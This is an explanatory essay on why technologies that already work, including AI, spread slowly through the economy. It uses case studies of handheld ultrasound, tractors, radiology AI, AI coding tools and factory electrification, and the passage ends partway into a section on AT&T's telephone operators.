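# Adoption frictions that AI forecasts overlook: workflow, convenience, ownership and hygiene

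## From capability to economic effect

Adoption frictions are the costs and delays that hold back the use of a technology that already works. Economists usually treat them as part of technology diffusion, the spread of new tools and methods through firms and households. Many are mundane, such as the need for someone to rearrange a hospital ward, tidy a customer database, wipe down a probe, or take responsibility for the machine's mistakes. These frictions matter for artificial intelligence because most forecasts of its economic effect start from what AI systems can do, but much else has to happen before a system that does a task well increases a country's output.

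Software that processes insurance claims, for example, may score well on a file of old claims. That is evidence of its *capability*, meaning what a technology can do under good conditions, in a test or a demonstration. To have an economic effect, it then has to work reliably on site, with the insurer's own smudged scans and out-of-date forms, and the insurer has to adopt it. Staff have to use it for most claims rather than a few easy ones. This is *depth of use*, or how much of an adopter's work the technology does, as distinct from whether anyone there uses it at all. The work around it also has to change, since settling a claim in a second gains little if the file then waits four days for a signature. Finally, output has to rise, either because the insurer handles more claims or because it handles the same number with fewer people and the others find useful work to do. A forecast of economic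 effect has to cover all of these steps, and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the next.

A *complement* is anything else that must be in place before a technology produces economic benefits, such as a new floor plan, clean records or trained staff. A *friction* is a cost or delay that comes from a missing complement and would remain even if the technology's test results were perfect. If the claims software misreads every tenth form, the insurer has a capability problem that a better model may solve. If the software reads every form correctly but the payment system accepts entries only from a named clerk, the insurer faces a friction that a better model won't remove. In real cases, it is harder to tell a friction from a product that is not yet good enough.

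Four kinds of friction come up often. *Workflow friction* is the one-off work of rearranging tasks, roles and systems around a technology. *Convenience friction* is the time and effort each use takes, such as fetching the tool, setting it up, explaining the job and checking the result. *Hygiene friction* is recurring upkeep, both literal, such as cleaning a device that touches patients, and figurative, such as keeping data, permissions and software in order. *Ownership friction* arises when the people who must adopt a technology or answer for it are not the ones who gain from it. For example, a claims department may pay for the licences and handle the complaints while the savings go to another department's budget.

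These frictions change differently as use grows. A large insurer can spread the cost of a new workflow over millions of claims, but checking each claim still takes half a minute. Ownership friction may cost the organisation nothing overall. It can arise even when the gains comfortably exceed the costs, if the gains go to someone other than the person who bears those costs.

### The three-factor forecast

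The usual way to turn capability into an economic number is to multiply three things:

gain = share of output exposed × share of exposed tasks where AI is in use × cost saving

Output counts as *exposed* if it comes from tasks that AI could do or help with. Suppose 20% of output is exposed, firms use AI in 25% of the exposed tasks by the end of the decade, and AI cuts the cost of a task by 30% where they use it. Then the gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5%. This is a one-time rise in the level of output, which adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years.

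Capability research can inform the exposed share, because people can go through lists of occupational tasks and judge which ones a model could handle. It can also inform the cost saving, because researchers can time workers with and without the tool. It provides no similar evidence for the 25% in the middle. Forecasters typically assume that number, perhaps by borrowing the curve of an older technology, and the formula gives no reason to choose 25% over 5% or 80%. The gain in the example would be 0.3% at 5% and 4.8% at 80%, a sixteenfold difference. This one assumed number has to represent most of the chain, covering reliability on site, adoption, depth of use and a good part of the changed work.

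Frictions also affect the cost saving. A trial usually supplies the complements (a working login, trained users, somebody to fix things), so it measures the saving without these frictions. The factors also aren't independent. Firms will probably adopt first where the saving is largest, and if they do, multiplying the averages understates the early gain. Published AI forecasts differ in how they handle these problems. The frictions within the middle factor are easier to see with a medical device, because doctors have had more than a decade to adopt it.

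### Handheld ultrasound and the stethoscope

Ultrasound machines make pictures from the echoes of high-pitched sound. In the decade before 2014, manufacturers shrank them enough to fit in the pocket of a white coat. This made it easier for treating doctors to do point-of-care ultrasound, a short bedside scan to answer one question, such as whether there is fluid around the heart. The stethoscope, which René Laennec invented in 1816, seemed obsolete.

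In May 2014 *Will ultrasound scanners replace the stethoscope?* (Wittenberg 2014), published in the *BMJ*, reported that portable machines cost as little as £5,000 and gave images almost as good as those from large ones. The same month, in I.M. Matters' *Portable ultrasound scopes out a new role*, the New York cardiologist Jagat Narula said the devices were about to make the stethoscope obsolete. "If you are not able to image," he said, "you are not a doctor." He expected the price to fall from roughly $8,000 to $2,000 within two years. By August Kaul (2014), in *Pocket ultrasound devices*, was calling on colleagues to discard the stethoscope.

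They had good evidence. Sanjiv Kaul had worked with Manish Mehta and others on *Handheld ultrasound versus physical examination in patients referred for transthoracic echocardiography* (2014), a trial with 250 patients who were due a full echocardiogram, the standard ultrasound examination of the heart. Before the echocardiogram, one cardiologist gave each patient a physical examination and another used a handheld scanner. The echocardiogram then showed abnormalities in 142 patients. The cardiologists with scanners had caught 82% of these cases, and those relying on physical examination 47%. For substantial valve disease, the figures were 71% and 31%. Among the 108 patients with normal echocardiograms, the cardiologists without a scanner still wanted further tests for 82%, compared with 56% for those with one. The trial's cost model estimated about $644 per patient with the scanner and $707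 without. MDedge's *Handheld ultrasound outperforms cardiologist's physical exam* reported that GE Healthcare, which sells the scanner, paid for the trial, but the gap in accuracy is too wide for that to be much of a concern. Medical students also got good results with a hand-carried scanner after 18 hours' training, finding 75% of 239 abnormalities in *Comparison of Effectiveness of Hand-Carried Ultrasound to Bedside Cardiovascular Physical Examination* (2005).

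The devices did have gaps. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, *Insonation versus Auscultation in Valvular Disorders* compared four studies and found handheld scanning no more accurate than a physical examination. This may be partly because most handhelds lack spectral Doppler, a mode for measuring how fast blood flows, as *Handheld echocardiography in patients with cardiovascular disease* notes. Wilkinson and Lim, who use handhelds regularly, advise in *The Future Is Getting Smaller* (2021) treating them as an extension of the physical examination, better for confirming a suspicion than for ruling one out. The claim that handhelds would replace the stethoscope was therefore always an overstatement. It was reasonable to expect doctors to scan most patients with a suspected heart problem, but that did not become routine either.

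Price and training explain much of the delay. In 2018 Masood Ahmad, a Texas professor who had nearly given up his stethoscope, put the cost of a handheld ultrasound device at $10,000 to $12,000 and called it the only thing preventing mass use, according to Texas Medical Center's *Could a Handheld Ultrasound Replace the Stethoscope?*. Prices had not fallen to Narula's $2,000. Training came up even more often. *Multispecialty comparison of point-of-care-ultrasound use, training, and barriers* (Resop, Bales and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of US veterans' hospitals in 2019 and 2020, in which 87% of the chiefs of hospital medicine (the doctors who look after general inpatients) named a lack of trained colleagues as a barrier. Unlike the price of the device, missing training is a friction by the definition above, because trained staff are a complement, although it fits none of the four kinds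 neatly.

Several institutions have in effect tested what happens when users don't have to pay for scanners. The University of Bonn lent handheld scanners to 40 final-year medical students for four months and offered them optional courses. *First insights of integrating the Bonn Internship Curriculum* (Höhne, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 67% of the 21 students who responded had used the device on their own four times or fewer. In Hungary, the government paid for scanners in general practices, but *Is it worth trying?* (Kiss-Kovács, Morvai-Illés and colleagues, 2024) describes day-to-day use as limited. Removing the cost of the hardware was evidently not enough to make its use routine, which points to more mundane obstacles.

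An ultrasound scan takes longer than listening. In the Oregon trial, it took 8.2 minutes on average, even with cardiologists scanning, against 5 for the physical examination. A French doctor on home visits estimated that it added more than 15 minutes to a consultation. In *Barriers to Point-of-Care Ultrasound Utilization Among Emergency Medicine Residents in Riyadh*, residents ranked lack of time as their main obstacle and also cited difficulty finding the machine and getting gel.

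The evidence is mixed on whether giving doctors their own portable scanners leads them to scan more. At Stanford, Buesing, Weng and colleagues gave 24 interns a personal handheld device, while 23 others had to sign out a single shared one from the unit secretary (*Handheld Ultrasound Device Usage and Image Acquisition Ability Among Internal Medicine Trainees*). The first group reported 6.8 scans a week and the second 6.4, a difference well within chance. The trial was small (by the researchers' own calculation it needed 128 interns) and relied on the interns' own counts. Glogoza, Urbach and colleagues (2020), in *Tablet vs. station-based laptop ultrasound devices*, found more scanning when ward teams had their own tablet devices. Perhaps lack of time limits scanning everywhere, and having to fetch the machine adds to the problem where it is a long walk away.

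Bedside ultrasound also raises the question of how to record the exam. A doctor who listens to a chest writes a line in the notes. In *The Humble Stethoscope*, a reply to claims that the stethoscope was dead, the physician Sumit Som asked whether a line is enough for a scan, or whether the doctor must archive the images and write a formal report. He also asked who would be liable for a finding that the doctor missed. Hospitals were slow to build routines for this. Resop and colleagues found that only 4% to 15% of the specialty groups in veterans' hospitals saved their bedside images. Training and easier access to equipment can reduce this workflow friction. At two American residency programmes, Piro, Carney and Smith (2024), in *Just In Time! Assessment of Internal Medicine Resident Point of Care Ultrasound*, taught residents the filing procedure, then added short practical sessions and put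 handhelds in the team rooms. Self-reported saving of images rose from 17% to 57%, though competing demands on their time remained the residents' main complaint.

Ultrasound probes also need cleaning because they touch one patient after another. At a Nebraska hospital, Van Kalsbeek, Enroth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving hospital-based point-of-care ultrasound cleaning practices using targeted interventions*, put invisible fluorescent gel on 12 frequently touched spots on each of four shared, full-size machines and checked them twice a week with an ultraviolet lamp. Users had cleaned 62% of the spots, and the arrival of Covid-19 made no difference. The figure rose to 89% after the researchers put a tub of wipes and instructions on every machine. Jerry and Gopalan (2025), in *A probe into probe use*, found the same causes of poor cleaning in a Dublin hospital: people did not know the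 procedure, lacked supplies or lacked time. Both teams showed that busy users skip cleaning, which puts patients at risk, but neither showed that having to clean puts doctors off scanning. Handhelds should be easier to wipe than carts, as Wilkinson and Lim point out, but they bring other practical problems. Four of the Bonn students had login problems to the end or never received a user ID. Another could not take the iPad that served as the screen into the operating theatre because it was too big, and intensive care did not allow personal devices.

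Ownership was the clearest economic problem. A doctor who wanted a scanner often had to buy it and also bore the extra minutes and legal exposure, while the saving went to whoever paid for the tests. Janice Boughton, an Idaho internist whom I.M. Matters interviewed, paid a little over $8,000 for hers and then spent days to weeks at a time on courses. The Oregon researchers' saving of $63 a patient came largely from avoided tests, which earn a hospital money under fee-for-service payment. Kaul wrote at the time that such a system gives doctors no incentive to use the devices, and he hoped that a shift to fixed payments per patient would change this.

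More than a decade after the predictions, point-of-care ultrasound has spread a long way but is not universal. Boublay, Rippert and colleagues (2026), in *Use of point-of-care ultrasound (POCUS) in French urgent primary care*, surveyed a French network of doctors who make urgent home visits, between March and September 2025. Of the 211 who replied, 47.9% used ultrasound, and 41% of those users did so daily. But only 16% of the network replied, and enthusiasts are more likely to reply. If none of the other doctors used ultrasound, the true share would be about 8%. Only 15.6% of users billed for their scans, and respondents asked for a dedicated billing code. Non-users cited lack of training (63.6%), time (44.5%) and equipment cost (40%), while 23.6% doubted that scanning was useful.

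For comparison, Boublay and colleagues cite a recent Danish survey in which 11.5% of general practitioners did scans. They also cite Norwegian insurance records, in which the number of general practitioners billing for scans rose from 479 in 2009 to 2,078 in 2016, about 30% of the profession. A respectable share had therefore adopted scanning, but they used it little on average. They did 55,921 scans in 2016, about 27 each, or roughly one a fortnight.

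The supply of trained doctors should improve. Russell, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Point‐of‐Care Ultrasound in Undergraduate Medical Education* that 66% of the 130 American medical schools that responded had an approved ultrasound curriculum. AI may shorten the training too. In July 2026 the company UltraSight announced results, reported in DAIC's *Novice Users Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Cardiac Ultrasound Images With AI Guidance* (2026), from students who scanned hearts with a handheld device and UltraSight's guidance software after four hours of instruction. They took a median of four minutes, and the images were adequate for AI interpretation in 95% of cases. That would remove much of the training problem and some of the time problem, but billing, archiving, liability and cleaning would remain obstacles.

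A forecaster in 2014 could have applied the three-factor formula to the scanner, using the Oregon cost model's saving of about 9% a patient and taking patients with suspected heart trouble as the exposed share. The forecaster would have had to guess the middle factor, adoption, for which today's French survey alone would allow anything from 8% to 48%. That range implies a saving of between 0.7% and 4.3% on those patients' care. The arithmetic is crude because it mixes American cardiologists with French general practitioners and counts a doctor who scans once a month as a full user. But the sixfold spread comes entirely from the adoption rate, not from doubt about what the scanner could do.

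## Telling a friction from a technology that is not good enough yet

Arguments about frictions usually assume, often wrongly, that a technology was ready and people failed to use it. A device can do well in a trial and still be too narrow, too unreliable or too expensive for most of its potential users. The distinction matters for forecasts because adoption can take off within months of an upgrade if the technology itself was the problem.

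The most direct check is to change only the complement and see whether adoption jumps. The Stanford trial of handheld scanners did this by giving some interns a personal device while others had to sign out a shared one. A jump is good evidence of a friction, but the absence of a jump is weaker evidence against one, because several complements may be missing at once. Some of the Bonn students, for example, had a free scanner but no working login. The reverse experiment, upgrading the technology while keeping everything around it the same, is just as useful.

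When researchers can't run an experiment, they can compare sites that have the same technology but different complements, such as two hospitals with the same software, only one of which lets it file reports. If use differs, the complement is the likely reason. But the technology may face a harder job at one site, and then the comparison picks up a difference in how well it can do the job.

Economists can also work backwards from the adoption curve and ask whether improvements in quality and price alone would have produced it. They build a model in which buyers adopt as soon as it is profitable, feed in the real prices, and compare the result with what happened. The model has to include the price of the alternative, since a machine that saves labour is worth less where labour is cheap. If the model fits, frictions aren't needed to explain the curve, although they may still have existed. This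 check allows for a case the other two can miss, in which the technology worked and nothing was missing, but it wasn't yet worth buying.

### The tractor

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) explain why economists found the switch to tractors puzzlingly slow. The real price of a mid-sized tractor fell sharply between 1910 and 1920, and was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. Yet farmers bought tractors much faster after 1940.

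The best-known friction explanation for slow tractor adoption is a lack of credit. In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, Clarke (1991) calculated that, given the savings over horses, nearly twice as many farmers in the Midwestern Corn Belt should have bought a tractor in the 1920s as did. During the Depression, the share who owned one rose from 25% to 40%. Clarke argued that farmers had lacked finance and that two New Deal agencies made it safer for them to invest.

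Manuelli and Seshadri deliberately left all such obstacles out of their model. Farmers in the model can rent tractors, horses and land by the year in perfect markets, so nobody needs a loan and no farm is too small to use a tractor. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of inputs. Both tractors and horses need people to work them.

The economists first had to measure quality, so they used the prices, sales and technical characteristics of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate how much each characteristic added to the price. They could then split the average tractor's price into the amount of quality in it and the cost per unit of quality. Between 1920 and 1955, quality more than doubled and the cost per unit fell by about a third. The sticker price barely showed this because the two changes roughly cancelled out.

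They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Between tractor power and horse power it came out at about 5.5, which means that

tractor power ÷ horse power = constant × (cost of horse power ÷ cost of tractor power)^5.5

If horse power becomes 10% more expensive relative to tractor power, including the cost of the labour each needs, the ratio of tractor power to horse power rises by about two-thirds. The elasticity of substitution was 1.7 between tractors and labour and 1.1 between horses and labour, so farmers with horses found it harder to cut back on labour, and higher wages hurt them more.

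Manuelli and Seshadri chose the remaining parameters so that the model matched the ratios of tractors and horses to farm output in 1910 and 1960. They then fed in the recorded prices, wages, interest rates and running costs for the years between. The model followed the actual number of tractors closely, including the slow start and the acceleration after 1940. Wages accounted for much of this pattern. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. When the economists held wages at their 1910 level, the model produced about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, it produced far too few in every decade.

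Some of this fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model matches 1910 and 1960 by construction and its elasticities come from the same decades of tractor and horse numbers that it reproduces. With all the elasticities set to 1, it predicts far too few tractors. The economists did not fit it to farm employment, though, and its predictions there still have a correlation of 0.73 with the real figures. The model is limited as an answer to Clarke because it assumes perfect rental markets, which rules out a credit problem from the start. It shows that the adoption curve doesn't require a credit problem, but not that farmers could borrow.

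Comparing places gives stronger evidence against the credit explanation. Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, writes that early tractors could not drive through rows of growing corn without destroying the crop, so corn farmers could not have replaced their horses with one "at any price". In 1925 International Harvester released the Farmall, a general-purpose tractor that sat higher off the ground and had adjustable wheel spacing. Fixed-wheel tractors made up 96% of the four main manufacturers' output between 1917 and 1928, while general-purpose tractors made up over 85% between 1933 and 1940.

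Adoption followed the same sequence. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat was associated with 0.4 points more tractor adoption, while the share in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. Gross also doubts that credit was the obstacle. Farmers in the Dakotas led adoption in the 1920s despite foreclosure rates near 50%, and about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car when only 25% had a tractor. The New Deal reached the Corn Belt at about the same time as a tractor that could work there, so the jump in ownership that Clarke reports does not by itself show that finance had been the obstacle.

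Farmers may not have been very slow to replace horses with tractors. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode treated the shift as the replacement of old capital and found that it was far faster than people had thought. A farmer with healthy horses had good reason to wait until they wore out. Lack of credit probably held some farmers back, but most of the delay came from machines that could not do the job and labour too cheap to be worth saving.

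### Radiology AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, July 2026) reports that the number of US radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay was $571,000, and employers had 7,469 job postings open in May. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis.

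Employment is a poor measure of adoption, though, because hospitals can use a tool heavily and still need more staff if cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them. This happened when hospitals switched from film to digital images. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that within a year of the switch at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. American hospitals also went digital in the early 2000s, and imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

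Radiologists' use of AI has grown but remains limited. About 11% of radiologists used AI to interpret images in clinical practice, according to a news article that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2021) discussed in *ai-promised-to-revolutionize-radiology-but-so-far-its-failing*. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* (2026) reports that roughly half of American radiologists now use AI in some capacity, which is a looser definition. Mousa describes the tools as often confined to assisting with a small subset of scans.

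The tools' own limits are one reason. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 radiology models by 2025, but most looked for a single finding in one type of image. About 60% of them dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. This is changing, and some systems now generate preliminary interpretations or suggest diagnoses (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*).

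Accuracy has also fallen by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers tried a model on scans from other hospitals. That drop is a flaw in the technology, even though each hospital could retrain the model on its own scans. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, a mistake a better model would not make. Such models did well on tests that were too easy. Hospitals would still have to spend time checking a model that worked everywhere, and only that checking is a friction.

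Mammography offers something close to a test of changing only the complement, in this case payment. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, started paying about $7 extra per scan for its use. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Other large studies found much the same, and Medicare withdrew the extra payment in 2018. Paying for the software probably removed a friction, but the software wasn't good enough. A jump in adoption is therefore evidence that a complement was missing, but it is little help in judging whether the technology was ready.

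Other obstacles would remain even if a model's scores were perfect. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses made by software alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The FDA requires a new approval whenever a developer retrains a model. These are frictions by definition, but it isn't clear how much they hold back adoption today. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", but AuntMinnie's article argues that AI is not ready to replace them at any meaningful scale. Comparing hospitals that use the same software, where only some require a doctor's signature, would help settle this.

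Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time on reading. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases (1/(1 − 0.36)). Hospitals would still need nearly two-thirds of their radiologists for the same number of scans. The reading share is probably higher for the many radiologists who now work remotely. This limit belongs in the exposed share of the three-factor formula. It is not a friction, because no complement is missing.

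*Short Takes #2*, from Second Thoughts, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that lists of tasks capture a radiologist's job. He knew of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, and he suspected that the parts hardest to automate lie at the boundaries between tasks, where no benchmark tests them. Second Thoughts guessed that patchy adoption and messy, unstudied tasks mattered more than regulation. That seems right for the years up to 2025, when the tools were narrow and did not transfer well. Payment and liability rules will probably matter more as the tools improve.

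### AI coding tools

In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

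Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Much of the checking was necessary because the output was unreliable, though at the time someone could easily have blamed the extra work on convenience friction. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. Lack of practice doesn't explain the result well, since the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. They also found that AI did worse in large, complex projects and missed things that the developers knew but had never written down. Better documentation might have helped with that, and so might a better model. The researchers expected that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on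 the same kind of project.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 new ones 4% less. The ranges for both estimates include zero (for the returning developers, the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which will have put some people off. But adoption is not the problem for developers who refuse to give up AI on half of their tasks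 for $50 an hour.

Other evidence points to rapid uptake. By February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was writing about 4% of all commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who on average had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months. Half used Claude Code regularly. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. These estimates are probably too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge the effect of AI. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled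 researchers' effective output there, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

In those months the models improved, as did the software that lets them work as agents, while open-source projects did not reorganise themselves. One participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that later models could do vastly more with less guidance. METR has since run something close to the reverse experiment, in which only the technology changes. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. The pilot measured speed rather than adoption, but it shows how much a model upgrade can do when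 nothing else changes.

Coding tools do run into frictions, but mainly after the code is written. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding agents raised coding productivity across 718 firms, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output because code review became the bottleneck.

### Hindsight and selected examples

Of these three cases, only radiology still counts as friction, and only in part. Handheld ultrasound is a stronger example because a better scanner would not fix the billing and archiving problems, although some doctors doubt that scanning is useful at all.

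The clearest example may be one from Gelman's own work. He and his colleagues published a better way to analyse serial dilution assays, a common laboratory measurement. Seventeen years later, the laboratory machines still ran some version of the old software. Nobody had built a usable program that could handle everything that might go wrong with the data, though no regulation prevented it. But Gelman also says that building one was harder than they had expected, which suggests that the method was still some way from being a finished product.

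Hindsight makes frictions look bigger than they were. Because farmers eventually adopted tractors, it is easy to judge a farmer of 1920 as if he had turned down a tractor from the 1950s. Manuelli and Seshadri found that adoption looks slow if a 1910 tractor is treated as equivalent to a 1960 one. Manufacturers did not know that tractors would succeed either. In 1921, International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding their general-purpose tractor, and only the firm's president saved it.

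People also tend to cite technologies that spread slowly and then succeeded. They are less likely to mention hybrid corn, which went from 10% to 90% of its eventual use in 4 to 12 years. Most of the 265 innovations in one study took 15 to 30 years. They are also unlikely to mention mammography software, which spread quickly and did little good. A collection of neglected inventions therefore can't show how often frictions matter. Manuelli and Seshadri concede something similar about their own further examples, which include nuclear power and diesel locomotives.

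This matters for forecasters who estimate AI's adoption rate from an older technology's curve. The tractor's curve includes more than a decade when the machines could not work in corn, and a Depression that halved farm wages. Neither has an obvious counterpart in AI, where models improve within months. The curve for coding tools is more recent, but developers could adopt those tools without approval from an insurer or a regulator.

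## Workflow: redesigning the work around the machine

Coding agents spread quickly because developers could start using them without asking anybody. Firms still got only part of the benefit, because colleagues reviewed code no faster than before. Something similar tends to happen whenever a better machine enters an unchanged process. The step it speeds up may be a small part of the total cost. People have also arranged everything else around the old machine, which can stop them from using what the new one does best. To get the full benefit, they have to redesign the work, and someone has to figure out what the new design should be.

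### Co-invention

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, use *co-invention* to mean the inventing that users must do to make a general technology useful in their own work, as distinct from the original inventing by the firms that sell it. Workflow friction includes both co-invention and the cost of carrying out the new design, such as moving equipment and retraining staff. A firm that copies another firm's design still has to carry it out.

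Their case was business computing around 1990. Large organisations ran payroll, bank accounts and reservations on mainframes, central computers that did nearly all the processing while staff typed at simple terminals. Client/server computing instead split the work between desktop PCs and shared machines that held the data. By the late 1980s prototypes had shown its promise, and the makers of large computers soon lost sales and market value. But in the first years of the switch, the total mainframe capacity of corporate data centres kept growing, though more slowly.

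Hardware was a minor part of what these organisations would have to replace, making up between a fifth and a quarter of a typical computer centre's budget. The software contained each organisation's own routines, such as who could change a personnel record and how the change affected pay. Tens of thousands of these systems existed, no two exactly alike, and moving one to client/server meant working out all of its routines again.

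Bresnahan and Greenstein used surveys covering more than half of the large-scale computer users in the United States, which showed when each site started with client/server, when it moved further, and when it removed its last mainframe. They tested rival explanations for delay by checking which measurable proxies predicted what sites did. The data did not support the popular theories that suppliers had locked their customers in, that computing departments were obstructing change to protect themselves, or that buyers had misjudged the technology. Co-invention costs did help explain the delay. Complex or unusual applications raised these costs, and off-the-shelf software tools could not easily lower them.

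This is good evidence that redesign mattered, though it probably doesn't isolate its effect. Complex applications are harder to redesign, but they are also harder to run on immature technology, and some users told the researchers they were waiting for client/server systems to mature.

### Factory electrification

Economists' favourite example of co-invention is much older. When people wondered why computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors had once done equally little for factories.

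In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor's ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what this did to the work. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the product needed. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. A broken shaft stopped a whole room, and a broken engine stopped the factory. The holes that let belts pass between floors also let fire spread.

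When manufacturers began buying electric motors in the 1880s, most replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electric motors let a mill use cheap water power from some distance away, but the factory floor stayed the same. In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could shut down a department that had no work, and they typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving took at most 0.75% off the total.

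*Unit drive*, with a motor on every machine, looked worse by this calculation. Each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. Savings on power and maintenance roughly covered the extra cost, perhaps with a little left over. The main gain came from removing the shafts, which let manufacturers arrange machines in the order the work flowed, run cranes overhead, let in daylight, and extend a building without rehanging the shafting. A motor failure also stopped only one machine.

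In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had electrified, and said that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and the typical gain was probably smaller. But even a 5% gain would have been worth more than six times the best possible saving on fuel. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

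Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long the gains took to arrive:

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half of the power, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.2% a year since 1899. Over the next ten years it grew by about 5.6% a year. The technical literature suggests that unit drive did not become usual until after the First World War, which is consistent with the timing of this faster growth. The share of power supplied by motors was a poor guide to their effect because it did not distinguish motors that turned the old shafts from motors that had replaced them.

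Part of the delay arose because manufacturers had serviceable plants built for water or steam, and it didn't pay to scrap them early (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). The best layouts needed a new building, often with a single storey. The machines had to change as well. In 1901 machine-tool makers did not generally build their tools for direct connection to a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

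Regional utilities had also made electricity much cheaper in real terms from about 1914 to 1917. By the 1920s, mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave every manufacturer a reason to save labour. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to electrification and the new labour market together. They find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause but does not identify it. David had earlier estimated that growth in electric motors could account, statistically, for about half of the acceleration. It's hard to improve much on that estimate because the original returns of the manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification (2025)* explains that this has left economists short of data on individual factories.

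### AT&T's telephone operators

Factories varied in how well their owners understood motors and whether they could afford them. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for a century, had money, capable managers and its own equipment factory. It still took from 1919 to 1978 to replace the operators who connected local calls by hand, although Almon Strowger had invented a machine for the job in 1889. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used the company's archives to find out why.

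AT&T had a motive to automate. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs of callers, so the work grew much faster than the number of telephones. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators were more than half of its workforce. Its engineers expected machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%.

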